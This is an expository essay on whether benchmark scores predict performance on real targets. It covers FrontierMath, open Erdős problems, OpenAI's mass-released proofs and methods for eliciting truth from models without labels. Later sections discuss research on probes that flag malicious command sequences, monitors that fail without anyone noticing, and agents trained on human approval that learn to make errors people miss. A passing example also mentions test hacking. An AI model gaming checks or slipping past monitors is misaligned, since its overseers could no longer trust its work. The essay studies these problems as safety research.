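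Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not solve the problem. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) argues that language models cannot reliably judge which of their knowledge is from after a given date. Tests for memorised text do not solve the problem either, because a model can benefit from what it learned without recalling any passage. *TEMPO* (2026) describes this as using general knowledge of later events. For example, a model that had read reviews reporting that a class of drugs failed could predict the failure of a trial of one of those drugs without having seen the trial's report.

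### Published experiments are a selected group

Even a test with no leaks contains only results that somebody thought worth publishing. Suppose laboratories run 100 experiments to see whether a treatment works. It works in 30, and journals publish 80% of the successes and 20% of the failures.

| | Run | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment worked | 30 | 24 |
| Treatment did not work | 70 | 14 |
| Share that worked | 30% | 63% |

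A model that always predicts success would be right on 63% of the published experiments and 30% of all those run. Like the men who had biopsies, the published experiments differ from the rest in what the test is meant to measure. A solver can also exploit this selection, as it did with the question about the queen. One SciPredict question asks for the difference in healing scores between rats whose injured tendons received a gel and rats that received the gel plus a drug. A model can guess that the drug helped just because the experiment was published, and the paper did report that it helped.

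Selection can also make a test harder, because journals favor surprising results. If a model learned its expectations from earlier papers, it is most likely to get the surprising findings wrong. Nobody can tell the net effect from the published results alone.

News reports select events in a similar way, and Paleka and colleagues show how much a solver can gain from that selection. They trained a small language model from 2021 on part of an existing set of four-option forecasting questions written from news articles. The model had no information about the events, yet it scored up to 80% on later questions, where guessing gives 25%. A builder can use the same method as a check, since a weak model that does well without knowing the subject must be using cues in the questions.

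One remedy is to use experiments whose designs researchers registered in advance, which makes it harder to report only the outcomes that worked. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such survey experiments with 476 measured effects and had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative Americans. The predicted and actual effects correlated at 0.85. This is a strong result, but survey experiments measure how people respond to text, which a model trained on human writing is unusually well suited to predict.

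### Experiments run for the test

The surest way to avoid selection is to run the experiments yourself and keep every result. This is practical in machine learning, because many experiments need only a computer. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (October 2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had three language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight prediction tasks, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. The models carried out each change and measured the new score. The researchers dropped 19 changes because a run failed or a prediction was unusable. They kept the other 269 results whether or not the change had helped, and no model could have read any of them beforehand.

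Five models then predicted the new score from the old one, a description of the change and the edited code. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction of the change right 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half the variation in the outcomes (R² = 0.49). The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time, with an R² of 0.13. All five underestimated large changes. For example, when the true change was two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2.

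If prediction errors follow a bell curve, the idea a model ranks highest in a large set will on average achieve a fraction √R² of the best idea's gain. For Opus 5.5 that fraction is 70%, which would already help a researcher decide what to run first. But accuracy depended heavily on the task. The R² for Opus 5.5 ranged from 0.39 on dog breeds to 0.94 on spotting abusive comments, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. A researcher with a task outside the eight tested would have little idea how accurate the predictions were.

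To get a balanced set, Bansal and colleagues asked the models to make the score worse in half the cases, which may also have made the direction easier to predict. They wanted plausible proposals instead of sabotage, and many changes had the opposite effect to the one intended. Still, a predictor that recognised a change as meant to do harm would often be right, and real researchers seldom propose such changes. A score for only the changes meant as improvements would better estimate how well a model predicts the effects of changes researchers propose. The eight tasks also come from old public competitions, so the models may have read discussions of what works on them.

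Chemists and biologists cannot run hundreds of experiments just to test a model, but they can record its predictions for experiments they already plan to run. *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), a test of whether models can anticipate the topics of later papers, also recommends recording forecasts before the papers appear. A laboratory that recorded predictions for every planned experiment, and included the experiments it never published, would avoid leakage and selection by journals, but not the selection caused by its own choice of which compounds to make.

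## FrontierMath and open problems whose answers are easy to check

For many mathematical questions, checking an answer takes far less work than finding it, and there is no need to wait for experiments, as there is with a model's predictions in chemistry. For example, a solver looking for the two primes whose product is 884,339 can divide by each prime in turn, starting from 2, and will find the smaller factor, 887, at the 154th division. Confirming that 887 and 997 are the factors then takes one multiplication. For two ten-digit primes, the same search could take up to 455 million divisions, but the check would still take one multiplication.

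A test builder can therefore make questions harder without making them slower to mark. First Proof's referees needed about a day and a half of expert time per solution, while a program can multiply a million pairs of primes in less than a second. The builder can also choose the primes first, which makes them a planted solution like those in the spin-glass tests.

Anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, even if nobody knew them before. Most benchmarks instead store the question author's own answer, and a program compares the solver's answer with it. This limits the benchmark to questions their authors can solve, and the stored answer may be wrong, as some were in Humanity's Last Exam.

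### How FrontierMath works

Epoch AI, a research organisation, introduced the FrontierMath benchmark in November 2024. Epoch asked mathematicians for original problems with definite answers, such as a large whole number or an exact formula, that a program could check against a stored answer. The chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics had to be below about 1%, which rules out yes-or-no questions. Other mathematicians reviewed each problem and its difficulty rating, which covered the background a solver needs, the hours needed to find the key idea, and the hours needed to carry it out.

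Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three tiers as running from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for advanced graduate students, and Tier 4 as research-level mathematics. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) estimates that a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. The model can run Python code while it works, then submits a short program that must return the answer within 30 seconds. It scores one point or none.

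The rule against guessing does not stop a solver from extending a pattern it cannot prove. For example, joining every pair of points on a circle with straight lines divides the inside into at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions for one to five points. A solver might then answer 32 for six points, but the maximum is 31. In many other problems the pattern does continue, and a solver that extends it gets the same credit as one that can prove it.

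Scores on Tier 4 rose from almost nothing to almost everything in 14 months:

| Date | Model | Tier 4 score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Best model at launch | about 5% | original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | corrected |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported the first and last figures. The others come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a blog post by the vendor Digital Applied. The corrected tier has 43 problems, and Epoch has made two of them public, so 97.6% is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 private ones. QbitAI also reported that Astra later solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

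OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch withheld the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems in total, five of the 20 withheld (25%) and three of the 28 OpenAI had access to (11%). There is no sign that access helped, but eight successes are too few to rule it out.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

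In May 2026 Epoch announced that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. After people checked the results, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. It had fixed 135 of the 350 original problems and removed 12, which together make up 42%. In Tier 4 it had fixed 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7, or 38%.

Epoch's summary does not give the number of errors that caused correct answers to be marked wrong. If all 19 errors in Tier 4 did, a perfect solver could have scored at most 62% on the old version. This would have little effect on low scores. The 5% scored by the best model of July 2025 would become about 8% if all its points came from sound problems, so the errors explain only a few points of the later rise. The effect is much larger on high scores, since a model that scored 60% might already have solved nearly every solvable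 problem.

Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than 100 runs of various models and projected that all of them together would solve less than 70% of the problems, however many times the runs were repeated. Epoch interpreted this as a limit on the models, but wrong answer keys would also produce such a ceiling, and Epoch made the projection before the audit.

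Digital Applied reports that all scores rose on the corrected set and that the models' ranking hardly changed. If reviewers looked mainly at problems where models disagreed with the answer key, part of the rise could be an artefact of the review, as with the corrections to Humanity's Last Exam.

### Questions written backwards from a fact

Outside mathematics, a task builder can make answers easy to check by starting from a fact and writing a question that makes it hard to find. OpenAI's *BrowseComp* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) has 1,266 questions for AI agents that search the web. One asks for the title of a paper at the EMNLP conference between 2018 and 2023 whose first author was an undergraduate at Dartmouth College and whose fourth author was an undergraduate at the University of Pennsylvania. A few searches can confirm the title, but finding it could mean looking up authors for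 thousands of papers.

The questions are hard for people too. When OpenAI's question writers tried to answer one another's questions, they gave up after two hours on about 71% of them. Their answers to the rest matched the answer key 86% of the time.

Questions written backwards from an answer give the solver cues. It can assume that an answer exists and that a web page documents every clue, so it can rule out any author whose education is not online. In real searches, people often misremember a detail or look for something that does not exist. The chemist might ask whether anyone has ever tested a compound like the new one. If nobody has, no page confirms it, and the solver has to decide when to stop looking. BrowseComp has no questions of this kind, and its long strings of odd conditions make it easy to recognise as a test.

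The answer key can also be too narrow. The writer knows that the answer fits every clue but can't easily show that nothing else does, so a solver who finds a second paper that fits will be marked wrong. Checkers for programming tasks can have the same fault, and Bercovich suggests testing for this by temporarily adding hints to the instructions. If a well-guided agent still can't produce an answer that the checker accepts, the checker may be at fault.

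### Problems that nobody has solved

Open problems are target tasks in the full sense, since nobody knows their answers. Some are still easy to check because the solution is an object that a program can test, such as a graph with certain properties. Adamczewski and Bloom describe two benchmarks of this type, HorizonMath (101 problems) and Epoch's FrontierMath: Open Problems (50 problems).

A program can confirm an object that exists, but a task has no solution if the object doesn't exist. Epoch estimates that this is true of 10 to 40% of its 50 problems, so a perfect solver might score only 60%. The check can also be too lenient. HorizonMath accepts an exact formula if its value matches a very precise numerical estimate, so it also needs a language model to reject answers that merely copy the number. Epoch counts a solution only after a mathematician has confirmed it, according to Epoch AI's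 *About FrontierMath* (2026).

Adamczewski and Bloom's own benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, requires formal proofs instead of objects. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and Bloom's website lists 652 that were still open in August 2026. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered the most interesting and difficult. Each is written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The solver has to prove the statement or its negation, so it gets no hint about which is true. A program then checks that the proof establishes exactly that statement or its negation and adds no assumptions.

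Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count it because the attempt had cost $405. Astra could exceed the limit because they had priced its usage at an older model's rates. Two successes in 68 attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to 10%.

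In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra solved five of the 68 at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 to $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Adamczewski and Bloom ran 172 attempts on 56 of the other problems, and none succeeded. Astra therefore solves a few problems nearly every time and most of them never, so its 3% score is not its chance of solving each one. Someone with a new open problem cannot tell from the score which kind it is. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

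Only a formal proof could serve as the check for Problem 1, which concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different subsets have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} works, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Earlier mathematicians had got the fraction down to 0.22, and Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that the fraction can be as small as one likes. But the proof does not give the n needed for a given fraction, so it supplies no set for a program to check.

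Requiring a proof in Lean also makes the task harder than the mathematics itself. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model's disproof of another Erdős conjecture, on unit distances, took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language and 1.2 million lines in Lean. Most of the extra lines derived a deep result that the 18-page version could cite. A model could therefore find a right argument and still run out of money before formalising it.

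A problem may be listed as "open" only because nobody has noticed its published solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found published solutions that Bloom did not know about, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and Weil deleted the post. Mathematicians have studied most of Bloom's 68 problems for decades, which makes an overlooked solution less likely.

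According to Epoch AI's page for the benchmark, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Later models may be trained on those solutions, so Epoch plans to drop solved problems and compare all models on the rest. This removes contamination, but the 51 remaining problems are the ones that Astra and everyone else had failed to solve, so Astra necessarily scores zero on them.

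### OpenAI's October manuscripts

Many of the 17 solutions came from one release. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Reports give several other counts, which describe different things. The manuscripts form 372 families, and a family can include a main result, companion arguments, consequences and alternative proofs, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had posed the model roughly 4,000 problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, for the website Paradigm 3, treat each family as one problem and break the 372 down:

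| | Share of the 372 | Approximate number | Share of the 4,000 posed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All published problems | 100% | 372 | 9.3% |
| OpenAI claims a full solution | 63% | 234 | 5.9% |
| OpenAI claims special cases | 27% | 100 | 2.5% |
| Complete proof in Lean | 42% | 156 | 3.9% |

The 9.3% is only a rough success rate, because it includes partial solutions and may include wrong ones. It also leaves out any solution that OpenAI did not consider important enough to publish, as described in International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. A few results, including the one on the Riemann zeta function, did not follow the standard procedure, which used an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result. Leech and colleagues report that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a rate of 45%, so the rate probably depends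 heavily on the choice of problems.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say which problems those were. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to publish the thousands of problems the model failed to solve. Other mathematicians suspect that the model itself generated some of the questions, because they are so specific. If so, the 4,000 would poorly represent the questions people bring, since a model may tend to pose problems that suit its own methods.

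OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had broken an argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI revised 14 more. These early corrections give only a minimum count of the errors, since more than half of the main results had no Lean proof and referees had read few of them.

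With a Lean proof, a person only has to check that the Lean statement means the same as the claim in the paper. Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed this for the release. Hindustan Times reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean proof for OpenAI's earlier Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the accompanying paper, though Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. Reading a statement is usually much quicker than refereeing a proof. For the zeta function result, the paper is 199 pages long and the Lean statement is nine lines.

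### What the Tier 4 score predicted

Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 but solved only five of Bloom's 68 problems, two of them within the budget. At its Tier 4 rate, it would have solved about 66. Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 and solved none. Astra's high score did coincide with an ability to solve some open problems, but it was no guide to how many.

The main reason the Erdős score is lower than the Tier 4 score is the same kind of selection that raises First Proof's scores. Authors had already solved every Tier 4 problem, usually within days, while mathematicians had worked on many of Bloom's Erdős problems for decades without success. Tier 4 also requires only a final answer, so a solver can rely on an unproved pattern, whereas a formal proof allows no gaps. The $300 limit lowered the Erdős score further, though raising the limit added only three solved problems.

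Scores also stop distinguishing models near the top of a test. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI expanded its evaluations on open problems after its model saturated the company's existing mathematics benchmarks. Its unreleased model could have beaten Astra on Tier 4 by at most one problem, yet it solved many of Bloom's conjectures that Astra failed to solve.

A small test of open problems would have been a better guide than Tier 4. Astra's 3% on Bloom's list is about a third of the 9% in OpenAI's release, while the Tier 4 score is ten times too high. The comparison is rough, because the models differed and Bloom had picked unusually hard problems.

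### Are checkable problems a special class?

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the vast majority of open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, not for an object that a program can test. Benchmark builders, in mathematics and in other fields, prefer problems whose answers a program can test. Bercovich advises builders to reject tasks with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun, though people pay others to do that work.

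The way companies train models may make the difference larger. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Scoring has to take little time and compute, so tasks that can be checked quickly are the easiest to train on and also the easiest to put in a benchmark. A model trained this way could be better at checkable tasks than at uncheckable ones that are otherwise alike. That would break the sameness condition, and researchers could not detect it from a higher benchmark score.

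One reply is that companies can also train on tasks whose answers can't be checked quickly. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three OpenAI researchers describe using general-purpose reinforcement learning on hard-to-verify tasks, without formal proof tools. Their model reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where people mark written proofs. But they acknowledge a wide gap between competition problems and research, so this result is only a first step toward solving research problems.

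Some evidence also suggests that skill at finding answers carries over to writing proofs. Astra passed seven of ten problems in First Proof's October round, where specialists read every line. Only 78 of the 372 problems in OpenAI's release (21%) were solved with counterexamples, according to Leech and colleagues, and most of the rest were solved with general proofs. However, Lean can check proofs automatically too, so a company could use it for training. These results may therefore show transfer from one kind of checkable task to another.

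The October manuscripts were less consistent in the qualities that Lean does not check. Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, and that another mathematician could not understand a paper about one of his favourite problems. But Hector Pasten, of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, found that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested showed a similar split between engineering, where one can see at once whether the code runs, and the choice of experiments. Both cases fit the objection but don't prove it, because clear writing and good judgement may be harder for a model however one trains it. Researchers who train models on easy tasks, hoping to improve them on hard ones, have to separate the same two explanations.

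Epoch could measure part of the gap by asking a model for a full proof along with each Tier 4 answer and having referees read a random sample of the proofs. Both scores would cover the same topics at the same difficulty for people, and only the kind of check would differ. If a third of the right answers came with broken proofs, a 97.6% score on answers would correspond to about 65% on proofs.

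## Datasets used in place of questions that no one can label

Epoch's mathematicians can write an answer key for Tier 4, and referees could read a sample of the proofs. For some questions, such as whether a long series of computer commands hides an attack, people can't reliably write the correct answer or check a model's answer. This is a problem for training as well as testing, because companies usually train language models on answers that people have written or approved. These models can learn to repeat people's mistakes, or to make false claims that people find convincing.

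Researchers have proposed two kinds of methods for getting true answers from a model on questions that no one can label. Easy-to-hard generalization trains the model on easy questions that people can label correctly, in the hope that it also improves on hard ones. Unsupervised elicitation uses no labels and searches for a set of answers that fit together according to the model. Both assume that a model has learned more from its training text than its ordinary answers show.

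The solver here is a model together with one of these methods. To measure how often it is right, researchers hide the labels of a dataset that people have already labelled, apply the method, and score the result against the labels. These datasets are the test tasks, and the questions that no one can label are the targets.

### Good results with hidden labels

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested easy-to-hard generalization on four sets of questions, ranging from third-grade science to college-level science and mathematics. They scored a model on hard questions after giving it no labelled examples, easy ones, or hard ones, and calculated how much of the possible gain the easy examples provided:

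(easy − none) / (hard − none)

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 66% with easy ones and 70% with hard ones, the easy examples recover 16 of the 20 points between no examples and hard ones, or 80% of the gap. For Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap, even with only eight or ten of them in the prompt.

This ratio does not measure how often the solver is right. Scores of 40%, 48% and 50% would also give 80%, even though the solver trained on easy questions would be wrong more often than right.

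The result also depends on how "hard" is measured. Hase and colleagues used seven measures, including school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps, and how badly other models did on the question. Llama 2's accuracy fell as questions got harder on every measure, so each one captures some aspect of difficulty. But the measures correlated only weakly and often ranked different questions as hardest. Matching test tasks to targets by grade level could therefore leave them badly mismatched in the number of reasoning steps.

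Easy examples helped less as the test questions became harder relative to them. On college questions, high-school examples in the prompt worked as well as college ones. Eighth-grade examples gave 74% of the benefit of college examples, and third-grade examples gave 57%. Sycamore's simplified circuits, by contrast, kept agreeing with the full ones as they grew. Hase and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to questions that nobody can label, such as unsolved scientific problems. They also could not rule out that Llama 2 had seen the hard questions and their answers during training, which would make the test scores too high.

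*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) also uses no easy labels. Its algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), starts with about eight randomly labelled items. It then picks another item, assigns it the model's most probable label given the labels so far, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the labels become easier to predict from one another, and occasionally even if they don't.

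Wen and colleagues illustrate this with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible sets of labels. Logic alone doesn't favor the set that calls honesty and correct code more harmless over the set that calls lying and hacking more harmless. ICM chooses among the sets based on what the model has learned about how people use the word "harmless".

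They compared models that used ICM's labels with models that used the datasets' own:

| Task | Accuracy with the dataset's labels | Accuracy with ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a school maths problem right? | 78.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer to a factual question true? | 92.0% | 90.9% |
| Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | 79.7% |

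The blog task is the most similar to the questions that no one can label, because people are bad at it. Five annotators were right about 60% of the time on 100 pairs of posts, but the correct answers are known because the bloggers stated their gender. ICM's score of nearly 80% therefore can't come from copying human guesses.

Wen and colleagues also designed an experiment to make ICM fail. They imagined a user who likes poems about the sun and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the word "sun". They then ran ICM with instructions to judge only which poem was better. It did no better than random guessing. No method could have done well, because the instructions did not mention the sun. But ICM produces a full set of consistent labels whether or not they match what the user wants, so a user with no answer key could not tell from the labels that it had failed.

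### Three ways the usual datasets are too clean

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, argue that such tests make the methods look better than they are. In the usual datasets, no feature stands out to the model more than truth does, true and false statements are about equally common, and the model can answer every question. Any of these properties may be missing from questions nobody can label. The researchers built datasets that lack each property and tried a range of methods on Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters.

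Several of the methods use a linear probe, which computes a score for a statement from the model's internal activations. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe without labels. It gives the model each statement twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get opposite and confident scores. Another label-free probe uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which the two versions differ most. An easy-to-hard probe was trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Bootstrapping uses no probe. The model labels some examples, those labels go into its next prompt, and this repeats for several rounds. Canavan and colleagues used bootstrapping instead of ICM because it takes much less compute and is about as accurate.

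To add a distracting feature, Canavan and colleagues gave the models a right and a wrong solution to each of a set of school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, with a line saying that a professor had given one of the two answers, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and changing the tense of one solution lowered it by less than 2. They suggest that the professor's opinion stands out more to the model than punctuation or tense.

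The effect was larger with features that occur naturally. One dataset contains political statements with separate labels for factual accuracy and political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, nearly every method's answers matched the political leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels at least as well as the labels for sexual explicitness.

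The balance between true and false statements had less predictable effects. Before training a CCS or PCA probe, researchers subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for the "No" versions. If every statement is false, every "Yes" version is a false claim and every "No" version a true one, so the subtraction should remove the difference between true and false along with the difference between the two words. Yet both probes did at least as well after training only on wrong maths solutions as after training on a balanced set, which surprised Canavan and colleagues. Training only on right solutions made the probes much worse, as they had expected.

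They also tested whether the methods could tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random safe sequence above a random malicious one, so guessing gives 0.5. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, as they would be in ordinary use, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded 0.75. That probe does not train on the commands, so the share of safe sequences cannot affect it. It scored 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, and a user without labels would not know which score to expect.

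In *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, a shorter account of the same work, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) explain that scores were low even on a balanced set of commands because of features such as answer length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a method that sorted them by length would learn little about safety.

The command dataset has its own cue because it comes from an earlier experiment in which a weaker model sometimes replaced a suspicious command with one of its own. These replacements appear in 58% of the safe sequences and none of the malicious ones, so a program that detected them perfectly would score 0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79 without any knowledge of security. Nobody has shown that any of the methods used this cue. But the weaker model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was also one of the two models tested, and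 it might recognise its own commands.

### Confidence about questions with no answer

For questions without a definite answer, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims, such as statements about gun rights, that are neither correct nor incorrect. A good method would give right solutions very high scores, wrong ones very low scores, and political claims scores in between. They measured this with

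relative confidence = ½Var(G) / Var(X)

where Var(G) is the variance of the scores on maths and Var(X) is the variance of an equal mixture of scores on maths and politics. It is 100% if every political claim gets the average maths score, and 50% if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Every method without labels for these tasks was below 60%. If the two averages are equal, 60% means that scores on political claims are spread about 82% as widely as scores on maths. Some of these methods also ranked right maths solutions above wrong ones more than 80% of the time, so good results on maths gave no warning of their overconfidence about politics.

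The values were low for different reasons. Some label-free methods had learned to separate maths from politics, while bootstrapping marked all the politically liberal answers as correct. Canavan and colleagues acknowledge that mixing such different kinds of text is unrealistic. Political claims are also an imperfect substitute for questions that are merely too hard. Whether the chemist's compound binds is a matter of fact, and a model that can't work it out might respond differently than it would to a matter of opinion.

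All three sets of tests also gave the methods help that would not be available on the target questions. A label-free probe finds a direction but does not identify which end means "true", so Canavan and colleagues chose the end that scored higher against the hidden labels. A probe that ranked 65% of pairs the wrong way round would therefore score 0.65 instead of 0.35. They also used CCS's results on the ordinary maths dataset to choose which layer of the model to read. On the other hand, they did not test methods that retrain the whole model, and they did not let their models reason in writing before answering. Newer models with time to reason might be less easily distracted.

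### Two remedies

As one remedy, Canavan and colleagues combined many probes, hoping that at least some would track truth. They used 128 or 256 probes, with either random directions or the main directions of variation found by PCA. In one method, they added the probes one at a time and reversed any that disagreed with the group so far on more than half the examples. In another, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy questions about numbers.

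The other remedy was to train one probe on both the label-free CCS objective and the easy labelled questions. The unlabelled data could point to features that matter in the hard task, and the easy labels could rule out features unrelated to truth.

Neither was reliable. Combining the PCA probes overcame the influence of political leaning in the political statements, but in the comments the combined probes still picked up toxicity instead of sexual explicitness. In the mixed test, a combination weighted by the easy questions also ranked maths solutions less well than some other methods. Without labels, a user would not know which case they were in.

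Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures could go undetected. Someone might see a label-free method do well on ordinary benchmarks, use it to look for AI systems breaking the law in ways people would not notice, and discover that it was inadequate only after it failed badly. The researchers add that their own datasets are also stand-ins, so a method that does well on all of them could still fail on real tasks for some other reason.

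### Why nobody can measure the match directly

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute make the objection in general terms in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026). They examine a plan to have AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next AI system is safe. Some of that research calls for judgements that have no clear standard and that people get wrong in systematic ways. Training agents on human approval would teach them to make the mistakes that people miss, so developers might train them on an easier task instead.

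In an example from Bowkis and colleagues, the real task is to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is honest, and the easier task is to predict the results of existing honesty tests. An agent that learned the easier task might develop a detailed understanding of what drives models' behaviour, which would also help with the real task. But if the existing tests measure honesty badly, the agent learns to predict the results of bad tests. The researchers conclude that "you cannot directly measure generalisation if you cannot evaluate performance on the true task".

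They divide the match into three claims:

1. Doing well on the easier task reliably indicates doing well on the real one.
2. This link survives the move from training to actual use.
3. Performance itself survives that move.

They worry less about the last two, because a developer can continue training the agent while people use it. This answers the third claim well, but the second less well. In actual use, only the easier task has a score to train on, so continued training could keep the agent good at predicting the results of honesty tests after those tests had become poor measures of honesty.

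Bowkis and colleagues suggest drawing test tasks with known answers from sandwiching and from research finished after a model's training cutoff. Both sources rely on answers that someone has already settled, so when a whole field is wrong, the answer key is wrong too. They mention the aether, a substance that 19th-century physicists widely believed carried light waves. If someone in 1880 had built a test from accepted physics, a solver that doubted the aether would have lost marks for it.

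They see two possible solutions. One is a theory of generalization good enough to predict how training on one task affects another, so that no one would need to measure performance on the real task. Current understanding is far from that. Canavan and colleagues did not foresee how a training set of wrong maths solutions would affect a simple probe, and it would be harder to predict how training on honesty tests would change an agent's research.

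The other way is to get better at judging the real task, for example by breaking it into parts that people can judge. Some parts will still be hard to judge, and the judgements are hard to combine when their errors are related. If such a procedure worked but cost too much to use on every answer, a developer could train on the easier task and use the procedure to check that the skill had carried over. This check would not depend on the easier task resembling the real one.

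### Testing the resemblance piece by piece

The strongest reply to Bowkis and colleagues is that a builder can check the match between a test task and a target one feature at a time, because many of the features that differ can be varied in data with known labels. Canavan and colleagues varied the balance of true and false statements and added distracting features, and Hase and colleagues varied the gap in difficulty. If accuracy barely changes when a builder varies a feature, differences in that feature are a weaker reason to distrust the test. If accuracy changes a lot, the builder knows to look for that feature in the targets. Google's estimate for Sycamore's hardest circuits relied on comparisons of this kind, and a direct calculation later agreed with it.

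Some of these features, such as mentions of an expert's opinion, are easy to find in the targets. But finding the share of true statements requires the missing labels, so the builder can instead report the lowest accuracy over all possible shares, which may be much lower than the accuracy on a balanced set.

Testing features separately can miss their combined effect. Canavan and colleagues suggest correcting an unbalanced training set by using a weak classifier to guess the labels and then rebalancing. But a distracting feature could mislead that classifier, and the rebalanced set would then have equal numbers of, say, liberal and conservative statements instead of true and false ones. None of their datasets was designed to test imbalance and a distracting feature together.

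Several reassuring tests are also weaker evidence than they seem if they share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about safety research, where ten papers might all depend on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each of five tests would miss a certain flaw 30% of the time. If their misses are independent, all five miss it only about 0.2% of the time. But if all five use school maths and the flaw never shows up there, they all miss it every time.

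Some differences are especially hard to vary. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may stand out to a model more than truth. A model that answered every question with what a well-informed person would believe would do very well on datasets labelled by such people, then fail on the targets where they are wrong. Adding a professor's opinion to a maths problem tests a simple version of this, because the right answer is known whatever the professor thinks. The blog task tests it too, because the bloggers' own statements provided the answers and people's guesses were poor. A similar test for research questions needs an answer that does not come from expert judgement, such as an assay result that contradicted what most chemists expected.
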